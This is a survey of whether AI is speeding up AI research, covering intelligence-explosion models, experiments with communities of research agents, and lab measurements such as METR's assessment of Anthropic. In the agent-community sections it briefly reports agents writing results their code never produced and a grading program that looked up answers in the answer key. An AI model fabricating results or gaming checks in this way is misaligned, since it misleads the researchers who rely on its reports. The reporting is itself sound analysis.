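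To judge whether progress would speed up or slow down, Eth and Davidson look at how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. This number, called the returns to research, equals λ/(1 − φ), so it is above 1 when λ + φ is above 1. For image recognition, estimates by the research group Epoch AI have a middle value of 1.4, with a likely range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI is 1 to 4, after allowing for improvements these figures miss. They lower it to 0.5 to 2 because past researchers had growing computing power, while their scenario keeps hardware fixed. That range extends to both sides of 1, so it includes both acceleration and slowdown.

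### How long each round of improvement takes

In the equation, an improvement is useful the moment it appears. In reality, it must first go into a new model, which can take months to train. Ord (2026) calls this delay the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, where it determines what kind of explosion is possible. The term refers to the time from one AI system to the improved system it helps to build, not to human generations.

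If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit into a year, so capability can't become infinite by any particular date. That would require the rounds to keep getting shorter, fast enough for their total time to stay finite. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If machines take two years to double their own speed, the faster machines need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings within four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time for a round can get arbitrarily close to zero.

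Even with a fixed delay, progress could be extremely fast. Suppose each round takes three months and adds the square of the current capability, starting from 1. The sequence is

1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806

so capability rises 1,806-fold in a year without any round getting shorter. This is an illustration of the mathematics rather than a forecast, but it shows that a lower limit on delay rules out infinite progress without ruling out enormous progress.

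Eth and Davidson respond to the concern that training time could slow progress. If a better method makes training 30 times more efficient, a company could use part of the gain to train a model three times faster and the rest to make it larger. Some improvements, such as better tools or instructions for an existing model, don't require a long training run.

### Work that machines cannot speed up

Amdahl's law, which explains why the chemist gained so little from e-mail, also limits how much machines can speed up research when some of the work still runs at its old speed. If that work took up 10 per cent of the original time, making everything else 100 times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of 9.2. Making everything else a million times faster brings the factor close to 10, which is the upper limit.

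Liang applies this to research done by people with AI. In his model, a task consists of many decisions, and a fixed share of them are novel, meaning that the AI can't predict what the person wants. People must make those decisions themselves and check the AI's work on the others. This work is the serial step, which adding more agents can't speed up. In one simulation where 30 per cent of decisions were novel, a much better agent cut the human effort per decision from 0.84 to 0.36 units, but a task twice as long still needed twice as much human effort. Liang notes that the simulations follow from his assumptions and do not test them.

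The tenfold limit depends on the share of novel work staying at 10 per cent. If AI improves until only 1 per cent needs a person, the limit becomes a hundredfold. Liang thinks his model is most likely to fail if agents learn during a task. He also accepts that computers can take over much of the checking where there is a clear test of success.

Results in mathematics already suggest that machines can do more than routine work. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, describes 372 groups of related results that OpenAI released in October 2026, which an AI model produced after the company gave it about 4,000 open problems.

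The limit also depends on whether more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. Benjamin Jones, who studied the burden of knowledge, examines such bottlenecks in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites his work for the point that if AI can do only some research tasks, adding more AI without more people brings smaller and smaller gains.

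Tadepalli's model shows how much flexibility matters. If people do a share h of research tasks and AI does unlimited work on the rest, total research can exceed what people could do alone by a factor of at most

(1/h)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ (sigma) measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another. If it can't do so at all, σ is 0 and a human share of 10 per cent gives Amdahl's limit of ten. Tadepalli uses a value of 0.61, which raises the limit to about 370. The gain is larger because all the human researchers can concentrate on the remaining human tasks, and because plentiful work on other tasks partly makes up for a shortage of human work.

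Progress could accelerate even if people always had some work left to do, provided their share shrank fast enough. Tadepalli finds that this requires rapid improvement in two areas. AI must take over more kinds of task, or human work will hold progress back. It must also do more research per unit of computing power, or a fixed number of computers will be spread over more and more tasks. Using recent trends, he estimates returns of 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency; both must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. These estimates are so uncertain that progress accelerated in only 49 per cent of his simulations. It accelerated in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

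### Whether experiments run out of computing power

Tadepalli counts only the computing power that runs automated researchers. AI researchers also use a lot of computing power to train experimental models that test their ideas. If a company had a million automated researchers but no additional computers, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for experiments to finish.

Davidson examines this objection using a standard formula for combining two inputs:

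Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Y is the speed of software progress, K is computing power and L is the amount of thinking. All three start at 1. The exponent ρ (rho) describes how well one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, the term L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so unlimited thinking can raise Y only to (½)^(1/ρ).

| ρ | Maximum speed-up with fixed computing power |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 |
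| −0.4 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 32 |
| −0.15 | about 100 |

Estimates for labour and machinery in ordinary industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15. The Epoch AI researchers who raised the objection used −0.4, based on American manufacturing. At that value, a software explosion would stop almost at once.

Davidson thinks such figures are a poor guide to AI. They come from cases where the ratio of workers to machines changed by a factor of about two, whereas automated research could change it by a factor of thousands. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter ones. And AI researchers can economise on computing power in ways that a washing-machine factory can't economise on machinery, for instance by testing an idea on a small model or stopping a failing experiment early. He considers a value between −0.2 and 0 most likely. At −0.2, the limit on computing power would matter little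 at first but a great deal later. In 2025 he tentatively put the chance of a software explosion at 10 to 40 per cent. He defined this as a gain, in under a year and without new hardware, equivalent to having at least 100,000 times more computing power for training.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well thinking can replace computing power in AI research. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that decade, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using far more computing power per researcher, thinking and computing power can probably replace each other fairly easily.

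Whitfill and Wu first estimated σ at 2.58, which means that thinking can replace experiments. Growth then accelerates under the familiar condition λ + φ > 1. But the largest models also grew over the decade, so an experiment close to full size came to need far more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu measured the number of such experiments instead of total computing power, their estimate of σ fell to about zero. At that value, thinking can't replace experiments at all, and growth accelerates only if φ > 1, which they find implausible. With φ above 1, growth would accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers.

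The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Both also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the earlier findings inconclusive.

Davidson argues against the version based on nearly full-size experiments. The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of computing power, so the number of nearly full-size experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. If such experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

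However, a University of Chicago team, writing for Epoch AI, reviewed past advances and found that researchers needed large amounts of computing power to develop and test the most important ones. Cunningham and colleagues also discuss evidence that many algorithms bring larger gains in larger models. With a fixed amount of computing power, improving such algorithms would eventually stop helping. But researchers may have found mainly this kind because they expected more computing power each year. If computing power stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well without that growth.

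Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether the feedback loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They estimated that making algorithms 1 per cent more efficient raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. For progress to accelerate, that increase must make research at least 1 per cent more productive, or about 15 per cent per point.

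Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, the scores of Anthropic's models rose by 16 points. Engineers at the company reported in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive. Even if that figure is right and the whole gain came in this period, productivity rose by only about 9 per cent per point, which compounds to about a factor of four over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey figure is probably too high but that the gain per point is rising. They conclude that progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration in September 2026 but might do so soon. This is compatible with Tadepalli's estimate of about even odds, because he asked what would eventually happen if recent trends continued.

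### Limits outside the computer

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that more research effort will speed up progress as much as these models imply. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they note that AI developers already rely heavily on AI, and they expect its role to keep growing gradually rather than suddenly take over. They also argue that AI researchers tend to concentrate on popular ideas. The field neglected neural networks for decades, and a large volume of new papers can make it harder for an unfashionable idea to get attention, so adding automated researchers could mostly produce more work on ideas that are already popular.

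A company could avoid some of that crowding by assigning a thousand agents to unpopular ideas, which no one can do with a thousand professors. But agents that are copies of one model may still approach those ideas in similar ways. DeBardeleben suggests using several different models, and warns that agreement between models is weak evidence when they have learned from the same data.

Narayanan and Kapoor's other main concern is that many technologies need real-world experience, which takes time to collect safely. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, reaches a similar conclusion even after assuming that AI is better than people at nearly all scientific work done on a computer. Scientists would then have more good ideas than they could test. Observing time on telescopes is limited, a specimen may take weeks to prepare, and a person or institution still has to take responsibility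 for a dangerous experiment. Likewise, if a chemistry project takes 7 days of thinking and 13 days of laboratory work, making the thinking instant would make the project only about one and a half times as fast.

AI can reduce some of this physical work. Simulations can rule out poor candidates before anyone makes them, and automated laboratories can run through the night. DeBardeleben expects automation to help most where samples and procedures are standard and least where scientists depend on a rare event or a single large machine.

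Progress could be much faster in fields that need no physical experiments. One example is the search for the largest networks in which each point has a limited number of links and any two points are within a set number of steps of each other. Computers can both search for these networks and check them. A public table lists the largest known ones, and by 7 October 2026, mathematicians and their AI tools had set 192 new records that year, improving 80 of the table's 126 entries. DeBardeleben notes that the data for earlier years are incomplete and that the timing alone doesn't prove AI caused the surge.

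## Experiments with communities of AI agents

AI agents can read each other's results as soon as they appear. Testing whether this makes them better at research requires comparing agents that share results with similar agents that work alone. Both groups need the same amount of computing, because more computing allows more attempts whether or not the agents communicate. Several teams have built communities of agents since 2025, but few have made this comparison.

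### Sharing papers and solutions

Schmidgall and Moor (2025), in *AgentRxiv*, had automated "laboratories" look for better ways to prompt a small language model, GPT-4o mini, to solve a set of 500 maths problems. Without special prompting, the model solved 70.2 per cent of them. Each laboratory was a team of agents that read earlier papers, planned and ran an experiment, and wrote a report, in about 1.4 hours on average. The laboratories posted their reports on a preprint server, where other laboratories could read them immediately.

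One laboratory wrote 40 papers in a row, consulting five of its own earlier papers each time, and its best method solved 78.2 per cent of the problems. Without access to earlier papers, progress almost stopped after about ten papers, at just under 74 per cent. Reading earlier work therefore more than doubled the gain, from less than 4 percentage points to 8. Because the laboratory was reading its own work, this result shows the value of keeping records more than the value of communication.

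Schmidgall and Moor then ran three laboratories at the same time and let each read the others' papers. These laboratories solved an average of 78.7 per cent of the 500 problems, compared with 77.4 per cent for three laboratories that ran separately. The difference is only six or seven problems, which could easily be chance. The best method from the sharing laboratories solved 79.8 per cent, compared with 78.2 per cent for the single laboratory, but this isn't a fair test of sharing because the three laboratories wrote 120 papers instead of 40 and cost $280 instead of $92. The best of three attempts would probably beat a single attempt even if the laboratories never communicated.

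The sharing laboratories reached 76.2 per cent sooner, after seven papers, while the single laboratory needed 23. If that means seven papers each, the sharing laboratories had written 21 in total, so sharing saved time but hardly any work.

Some of the reports also contained results that the code had never produced. Schmidgall and Moor checked the code by hand before counting a result, but the laboratories read each other's papers without this check, so instant communication could spread invented results as fast as real ones.

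*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) introduces EinsteinArena, a shared platform where anyone's agents can work on unsolved mathematical problems. For each problem, agents can use a discussion forum, a public ranking, the best solutions so far and a program that scores proposed solutions. The platform opened in March 2026, and by May its agents had set new records on 11 problems.

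One of these problems is to find how many equal balls can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions the answer is 12. In 11 dimensions the answer is unknown, and the best arrangement found so far had 593 balls. Several agents, including one called CHRONOS, made small improvements to an arrangement of 594 balls that still overlapped slightly. Then alpha_omega_agents submitted a quite different arrangement with less than a tenth of the overlap. Another agent, KawaiiCorgi, used a better method to shrink that arrangement's overlap to almost nothing. It found that certain quantities were very close to whole numbers, and rounding them gave an exact solution. Bianchi and colleagues then had agents extend the result to 604 balls.

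This is clear evidence that agents can build on each other's work, but it doesn't show how far the same agents would have got alone. Isolated agents might have set some of the records too, because the models were new and the problems were scored automatically. Bianchi and colleagues note that SimpleTES, a system outside the platform, has since beaten one of the 11 records. They also worry that a public ranking may encourage agents to pursue small, quick improvements instead of ideas that take longer to produce results.

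### Removing the shared record

In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) tested sharing more directly. Their system usually has nine agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents share the best solution so far, a log of every experiment, a list of dead ends and a forum where they criticise proposals before using computing power to test them. Gao and colleagues ran the full system on four tasks and then removed parts of it, keeping the computing power for experiments the same. Each row of the table has its own scale, and higher is better except in the last row.

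| Task | Everything shared | Results shared, no comments | Nothing shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which drugs may disturb the heart | 0.867 | 0.819 | 0.853 |
| Predicting communication between cells | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.435 |
| Predicting how drugs bind to blood proteins | 0.873 | 0.714 | 0.784 |
| Training a small language model (lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9814 | 0.9833 |

The full system did best on every task, though the benefit ranged from very small on the heart task to a doubling of the score on the task about communication between cells. On two tasks, agents that could see each other's results but couldn't comment did worse than agents that shared nothing. One possible reason is that dense networks suit advice better than copying, as they did in simulations by Akçakır and colleagues. With only four tasks, a few lucky or unlucky runs could also explain the pattern.

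Gao and colleagues also compared their system with Autoresearch, a single agent running on the same model. In the language model task, the team needed 34 experiments to reach a level of performance that took the single agent 65. When both started again from one of the team's best solutions, the team found seven more improvements in 93 experiments, while the single agent found none in 100. The first of the seven was a change the single agent never proposed. A group of identical models can therefore try a wider range of ideas than one of them, at least when they discuss what to try. However, the team used more tokens for the same number of experiments, so some of its advantage may come from extra reasoning rather than communication.

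Station, another shared environment, mixes models from different developers. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) used three agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and one on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The agents can send each other mail and publish papers in a common archive. Each new agent spends its first 20 turns in isolation, much as Derex and Boyd's human players worked in separate pairs before they met. An agent can stay for at most 150 turns, but a successor running on the same model can inherit its private notes.

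Du and Chung gave the agents research questions from three recent papers on AI, without the answers or access to the web. Station's agents rediscovered 62.7 per cent of the papers' findings on average. Two other automated research systems, Codex Multiagent-v2 and AI Scientist-v2, rediscovered between 14 and 21 per cent when given the same amount of time for experiments.

Du and Chung tested Station without two of its features, a supervisor that holds agents to the research direction they proposed and a regular pause for self-criticism, but did not test sharing separately. On one of the three tasks, removing these features cut the share of findings rediscovered from 75.8 to 57.9 per cent. Agents also moved on from projects sooner, after an average of 55.5 turns instead of 67. Station still did far better than the other systems, which found at most 19 per cent on that task. The rest of its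 lead could come from sharing, the mixture of models or some other difference in design.

Station has also produced new mathematics. *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) reports new results on five problems, including new arrangements of 604 balls in 11 dimensions. Some of the results came with theorems explaining why the constructions work, which makes them easier to build on than a list of coordinates.

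### Quick corrections and few new ideas

Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and their co-authors studied a much larger community in *A Society of AI Scientists* (November 2026). *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 936 agents in 35 laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace for twelve weeks. People chose the topics, hardware and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents produced 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models. They exchanged about 9,500 messages, or only about ten per agent, so the capacity of the channel did not limit them.

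The agents corrected errors quickly. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours of posting them. One laboratory founded a journal, whose agents wrote 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. When the reviewers ran out of credit, the agent editor read the code of three waiting papers and found a serious flaw in each within 15 minutes, whereas human journals often take months to review a paper. In one paper, a program meant to check answers was looking them up in the answer key. A hundred seconds after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own paper, found that test answers had leaked into it and withdrew it.

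Speed was most useful when agents ran the code instead of just reading the text. Reviewers who saw only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. One editor turned 276 criticisms into programs and ran them on the original data. About half of the criticisms marked major overturned a paper's main conclusion, as did a fifth of the minor ones.

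Agents were much worse at interpreting their results. Of 552 abstracts reporting no significant effect, 68 per cent treated this as proof that there was no effect, and fast communication doesn't correct a mistake that most of the community shares.

Ahmad and co-authors also compared 202 of the agents' studies with 202 human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models rated the papers on a ten-point scale, with authorship hidden. The agents' papers scored 2.0 points higher for experimental rigour and 2.1 points higher for keeping claims in line with evidence. The human papers scored 0.4 points higher for novelty and 0.3 points higher for significance. The agents' overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

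These scores should be read with some caution because the same project found that AI judges can be unreliable. It tested 21 set-ups in which a model judged papers from their text alone, and all failed a simple check using text with the words scrambled.

The difference in novelty was much larger when Ahmad and co-authors counted what each paper contributed. They compared 166 human papers with 125 of the agents' studies on continual learning, the agents' most popular topic. Continual learning is the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Ninety per cent of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method, a measure or a way of posing the problem, compared with 20 per cent of the agents' studies. Humans proposed a solution that beat the best existing one in 76 per cent of their papers, and agents did so in 11 per cent of their studies. However, the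 human papers had all been accepted by major conferences, which tend to select for novelty, while nobody had selected the agents' studies this way. The gap between typical human and agent research is therefore probably smaller.

The citations suggest that the agents seldom built on each other's work over many steps. If knowledge were accumulating, chains of studies, each citing the one before, should have been longer than random citing would produce, but they were not. The agents could read everything on the server immediately, so a delay in communication can't be the reason. EinsteinArena's agents may have built on each other's work more because they could tell at once from a score which solution was worth borrowing. A study that diagnoses a fault in its own test system gives later researchers less to use.

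Maier also describes controlled trials in which some agents could see each other's scores. These agents crowded around an early leader instead of exploring. Derex and Boyd's fully connected human groups did the same, so communication can reduce variety among machines as well as people. Crowding does no harm on a smooth problem, where small improvements are enough, so agents don't always need to hide their scores.

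### Low variety without any contact

Agents can also lack variety when they never communicate. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas, from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind power, using five language models and five ways of organising the agents. For each idea, the agents received five related papers and instructions to propose something new. Some systems had several agents discuss an idea, but the runs were separate, so no run could copy another's idea.

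Tang and Yang used a language model to turn each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the distance between ideas. A larger distance means that two ideas have less in common. AI ideas in the same research area were 0.554 apart on average, compared with 0.599 for human papers. The difference is only 7.5 per cent, but it appeared in all 12 broad fields except mathematics. A separate model compared each idea with its starting papers and found a new research question in only 10.5 per cent of the ideas, but a new method in 90.4 per cent.

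The AI ideas also stayed closer to their starting papers, at a distance of 0.322, than later human papers did, at 0.410. Part of this gap may arise because each agent had read all five starting papers, whereas a human paper counted as a follow-up if it cited just one. Its author may have been working on something only loosely related. The human papers were also finished research, while nobody carried out the AI ideas to see which were any good.

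### Results that wait for a reader

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) let much stronger models run for longer. In September 2026 they gave large groups of agents, mostly running on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, a research area but no scientific ideas, and told them to make useful progress without stopping. The subscriptions cost $800 a month, but the first four weeks of usage would have cost more than $15,000 at pay-per-use prices.

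Within a few weeks the agents had produced material for 45 papers in optimisation theory and physical science, 22 of them as complete drafts, and proposals for eight programmes of laboratory experiments. Some of the drafts claim to settle published conjectures. Gusev and Bernal Neira had found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but most of the work was still waiting. At three working days for each paper or proposal, a full review would take

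(45 + 8) × 3 = 159 working days

or more than seven months for one person. They consider three days short for a careful check, so the true figure is probably higher. Scientists in a survey that they cite also describe checking as a growing bottleneck.

For human readers the delay was therefore months, even though anyone could download the results in seconds. Agents can build on a result without waiting for a human reviewer, but they then risk building on a mistake. In one project, agents first reported proven bounds for 269 of 289 test problems. Another agent later discovered that the checking program had accepted invalid steps, and only 188 of the bounds passed a stricter check. The agents repaired the method and raised the number to 203, but any work based on the first figure would have needed rechecking.

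Gusev and Bernal Neira did not compare the group with agents working alone, so their report shows how much a group can produce but not how much communication helped. A larger project they describe has the same limitation. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had worked for 88 hours to produce a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Translating the proof into the proof-checking language Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. OpenAI used a powerful internal model and about 130 billion output tokens, either of which could matter more than how the agents communicated.

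### What causes the low variety

Fast communication, shared models and limited ability could each leave a community of agents with too few different ideas. The evidence suggests that communication is one cause but not the only one. Agents clustered around similar ideas when they could see each other's scores, but the agents' ideas in Tang and Yang's study were less varied than those in human papers even though no run had access to another.

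Using the same model probably explains some of the remaining similarity between ideas. In Tang and Yang's data, two ideas were on average about 0.55 apart if they came from the same model and 0.570 apart if they came from different models. Mixing models closed roughly 40 per cent of the gap between single models and human authors. The rest of the gap may remain because different developers train their models on similar text.

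Shared models also make agents poor at catching each other's mistakes. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which nine AI judges made the same errors so often that together they were worth about two independent judges. A standard formula shows how this happens. If n judges make errors that have a correlation of r with each other, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. Nine judges are worth two when r is about 0.44. At that correlation, a thousand judges would still be worth only about 2.3, so adding more copies hardly helps. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, describes one response to this problem. MoltJournal, a publication run for AI agents, chooses reviewers from different families of models where possible.

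Limited ability is harder to assess. If it were the main cause, stronger models should produce more varied ideas. GPT-5.4 was the only large commercial model that Tang and Yang tested, and its ideas were the least varied of the five models', with an average distance of 0.518. But its ideas resembled highly cited human papers more often than the other models' did. A stronger model may propose the most promising idea more often because it recognises it more reliably, which would reduce variety without making the research worse. One model is too few to establish a trend, and Tang and Yang did not test the newer models that Gusev and Bernal Neira used.

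To separate the causes, researchers could give several communities of agents the same problems and computing power, and change one thing at a time. If communication is the main cause, agents that exchange results less often should try more approaches. If the main cause is that the agents are copies of the same model, replacing some of them with equally capable models from other developers should increase variety more. If the main cause is limited ability, a stronger model should produce more variety even when all the agents are copies of it and communicate just as often.

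These tests would also need to measure the best result each community found, because a group can try many approaches that are all bad. They should include both smooth and rugged problems, since the value of contact may depend on how rugged the problem is, as it seemed to in the human experiments.

A first test of how communication speed affects progress would be cheap. An AgentRxiv laboratory cost about $93 to produce 40 papers. Researchers could let some groups of three laboratories share each paper as soon as it is finished, let others share only after every tenth paper, and prevent the rest from sharing. Ten groups of each kind would need 90 laboratories and cost about $8,400 in total.

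## Measured speed-ups in research done with AI

A trial like that would test communication on its own. So far, companies and scientists have measured how much AI speeds up research overall. A speed-up could come from agents that write code quickly, from having thousands of them, or from knowledge reaching people sooner, and the figures rarely separate these causes.

They also mix activity (what researchers do, such as writing code, running experiments and drafting papers) with progress (what the work achieves, such as a proof, a more capable model or a drug that helps patients). Activity is much easier to count, and it can increase far more than progress does.

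### More projects but no more papers

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a randomised trial by the company's own researchers. In March 2026 they recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents. They gave 400 participants, chosen at random, two months of access to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and surveyed this group and a control group over six months.

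The scientists with access used AI more for cleaning data (34 per cent, compared with 25 per cent of the control group), for analysis (42 and 35 per cent) and for checking that their results were robust (39 and 28 per cent). They started 14 per cent more empirical projects but did not submit or post more papers.

Six months is a short time in social science, and some of the extra projects may still become papers. The two groups' use of AI also differed by only 7 to 11 percentage points, because some of the control group used AI and many people with free access did not. The trial could therefore have missed a real gain among the people whose use of AI it changed.

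Researchers who had chosen to use coding agents produced more work than those who had not, and an automated grader gave their work higher marks. But these early adopters may have been more productive to begin with. The same doubt applies to most other figures on AI and research, because they come from people or companies that chose to use AI.

### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers the company's own research staff. Before June 2026, their coding agents ran for fewer hours in total than the staff worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and the top tenth of users more than $7,000.

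These are measures of activity. An agent-workday records how long an agent ran, whether or not it produced anything useful. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown greatly since then, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. OpenAI expects progress to grow more slowly than these measures, because the work that agents do worst will take up more and more of its researchers' time.

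OpenAI's researchers now post fewer questions in a main internal channel for technical support, and one team has stopped holding advice sessions. AI agents apparently answer questions that used to wait for a colleague, which shortens a delay in research, though OpenAI did not measure how much time this saves.

Another figure suggests that computing power limits the work. In August OpenAI restricted where its staff could run its Astra models, for security reasons. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra fell by 59.2 per cent in the training work that OpenAI tracked. About 85 per cent of the freed computing power went to other models, so researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run.

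Success on whole tasks is a more direct measure of progress. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

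OpenAI's second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November. Without help, the company's agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that take a person two to four hours, according to Efosa Udinmwen of the technology news site TechRadar (2026). They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

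How much time a 46 per cent success rate saves depends on how quickly somebody can recognise a failure. Suppose a task would take a person T hours, checking the agent's attempt takes c hours, and the attempt succeeds with probability p. If the person redoes every failed task from the beginning, the average time with an agent is

c + (1 − p)T

If an agent has a probability p = 0.46 of completing a three-hour task, and checking its work takes half an hour, the task takes the person an average of 2.12 hours, so they work about 1.4 times as fast. If checking takes an hour and a half, the average rises to 3.12 hours, which is longer than doing the task without the agent. The real saving could be larger, since a failed attempt may still contain useful parts. But a high success rate on one kind of task can matter less than a quick way of checking the results.

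### An outside assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic let METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, look for progress as well as activity. METR published the results in November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

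METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined test score that Cunningham and colleagues also used. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR had no decisive evidence for this share and thought other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

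The estimate also depends on which models are included. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4-fold. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's previous estimate was about 1.7, and that adding its recent unreleased models raised this to 1.9. People outside the company can't test those models.

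Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers. METR used its right to disclose the removal, and added that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers shouldn't assume that the full data would settle the question.

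Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, if automation is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). It therefore matters to the company whether the speed-up is slightly below or slightly above two. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

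Anthropic said in a public document in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Outside access is more valuable because a company may prefer a low figure if a high one would cross its own safety threshold, or a high figure if it is about to sell shares, as Anthropic was that autumn.

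METR's assessment is the strongest evidence so far that AI has sped up AI research, because it measures results rather than effort and outsiders did the analysis. In the survey discussed earlier, engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity, about twice the acceleration that METR found in the models' test scores. But an index of test scores has no natural unit, so twice as many points a year need not mean twice as many useful discoveries, particularly if high scores depend on the well-specified tasks that AI handles best.

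### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own research, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

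Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains was recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors. The News International reported this in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

The two statements may describe different periods, since the company released several models in October and November. Both could also be true of the same period. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI could be contributing a great deal while the index rises no faster than before, just as better communication may have hidden part of the long fall in research productivity. To tell these possibilities apart, the company would need to estimate how fast the index would have risen without AI. Until it publishes such an estimate,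 its October figures are better evidence than a remark in an interview.

### How scientists in other fields use AI

Many scientists, unlike software developers, can't test most of their work on a computer. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) examines how this affects different fields. Its researchers divided science into 7,262 tasks in 34 disciplines, according to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press. The tasks include cleaning data, forming hypotheses and designing materials. The researchers then sorted 128,914 Claude conversations and 78,135 Claude Code sessions by task, and surveyed 528 scientists.

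According to the Korean summary *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), the sessions came from personal subscriptions in August and September 2026, so they leave out scientists who use Claude through an employer's plan. A language model also rated how well AI could in theory do each task. For the fifth of tasks rated highest, scientists used Claude two to four times as much as the time spent on those tasks would suggest. They hardly used it for the lowest fifth, which includes most physical work.

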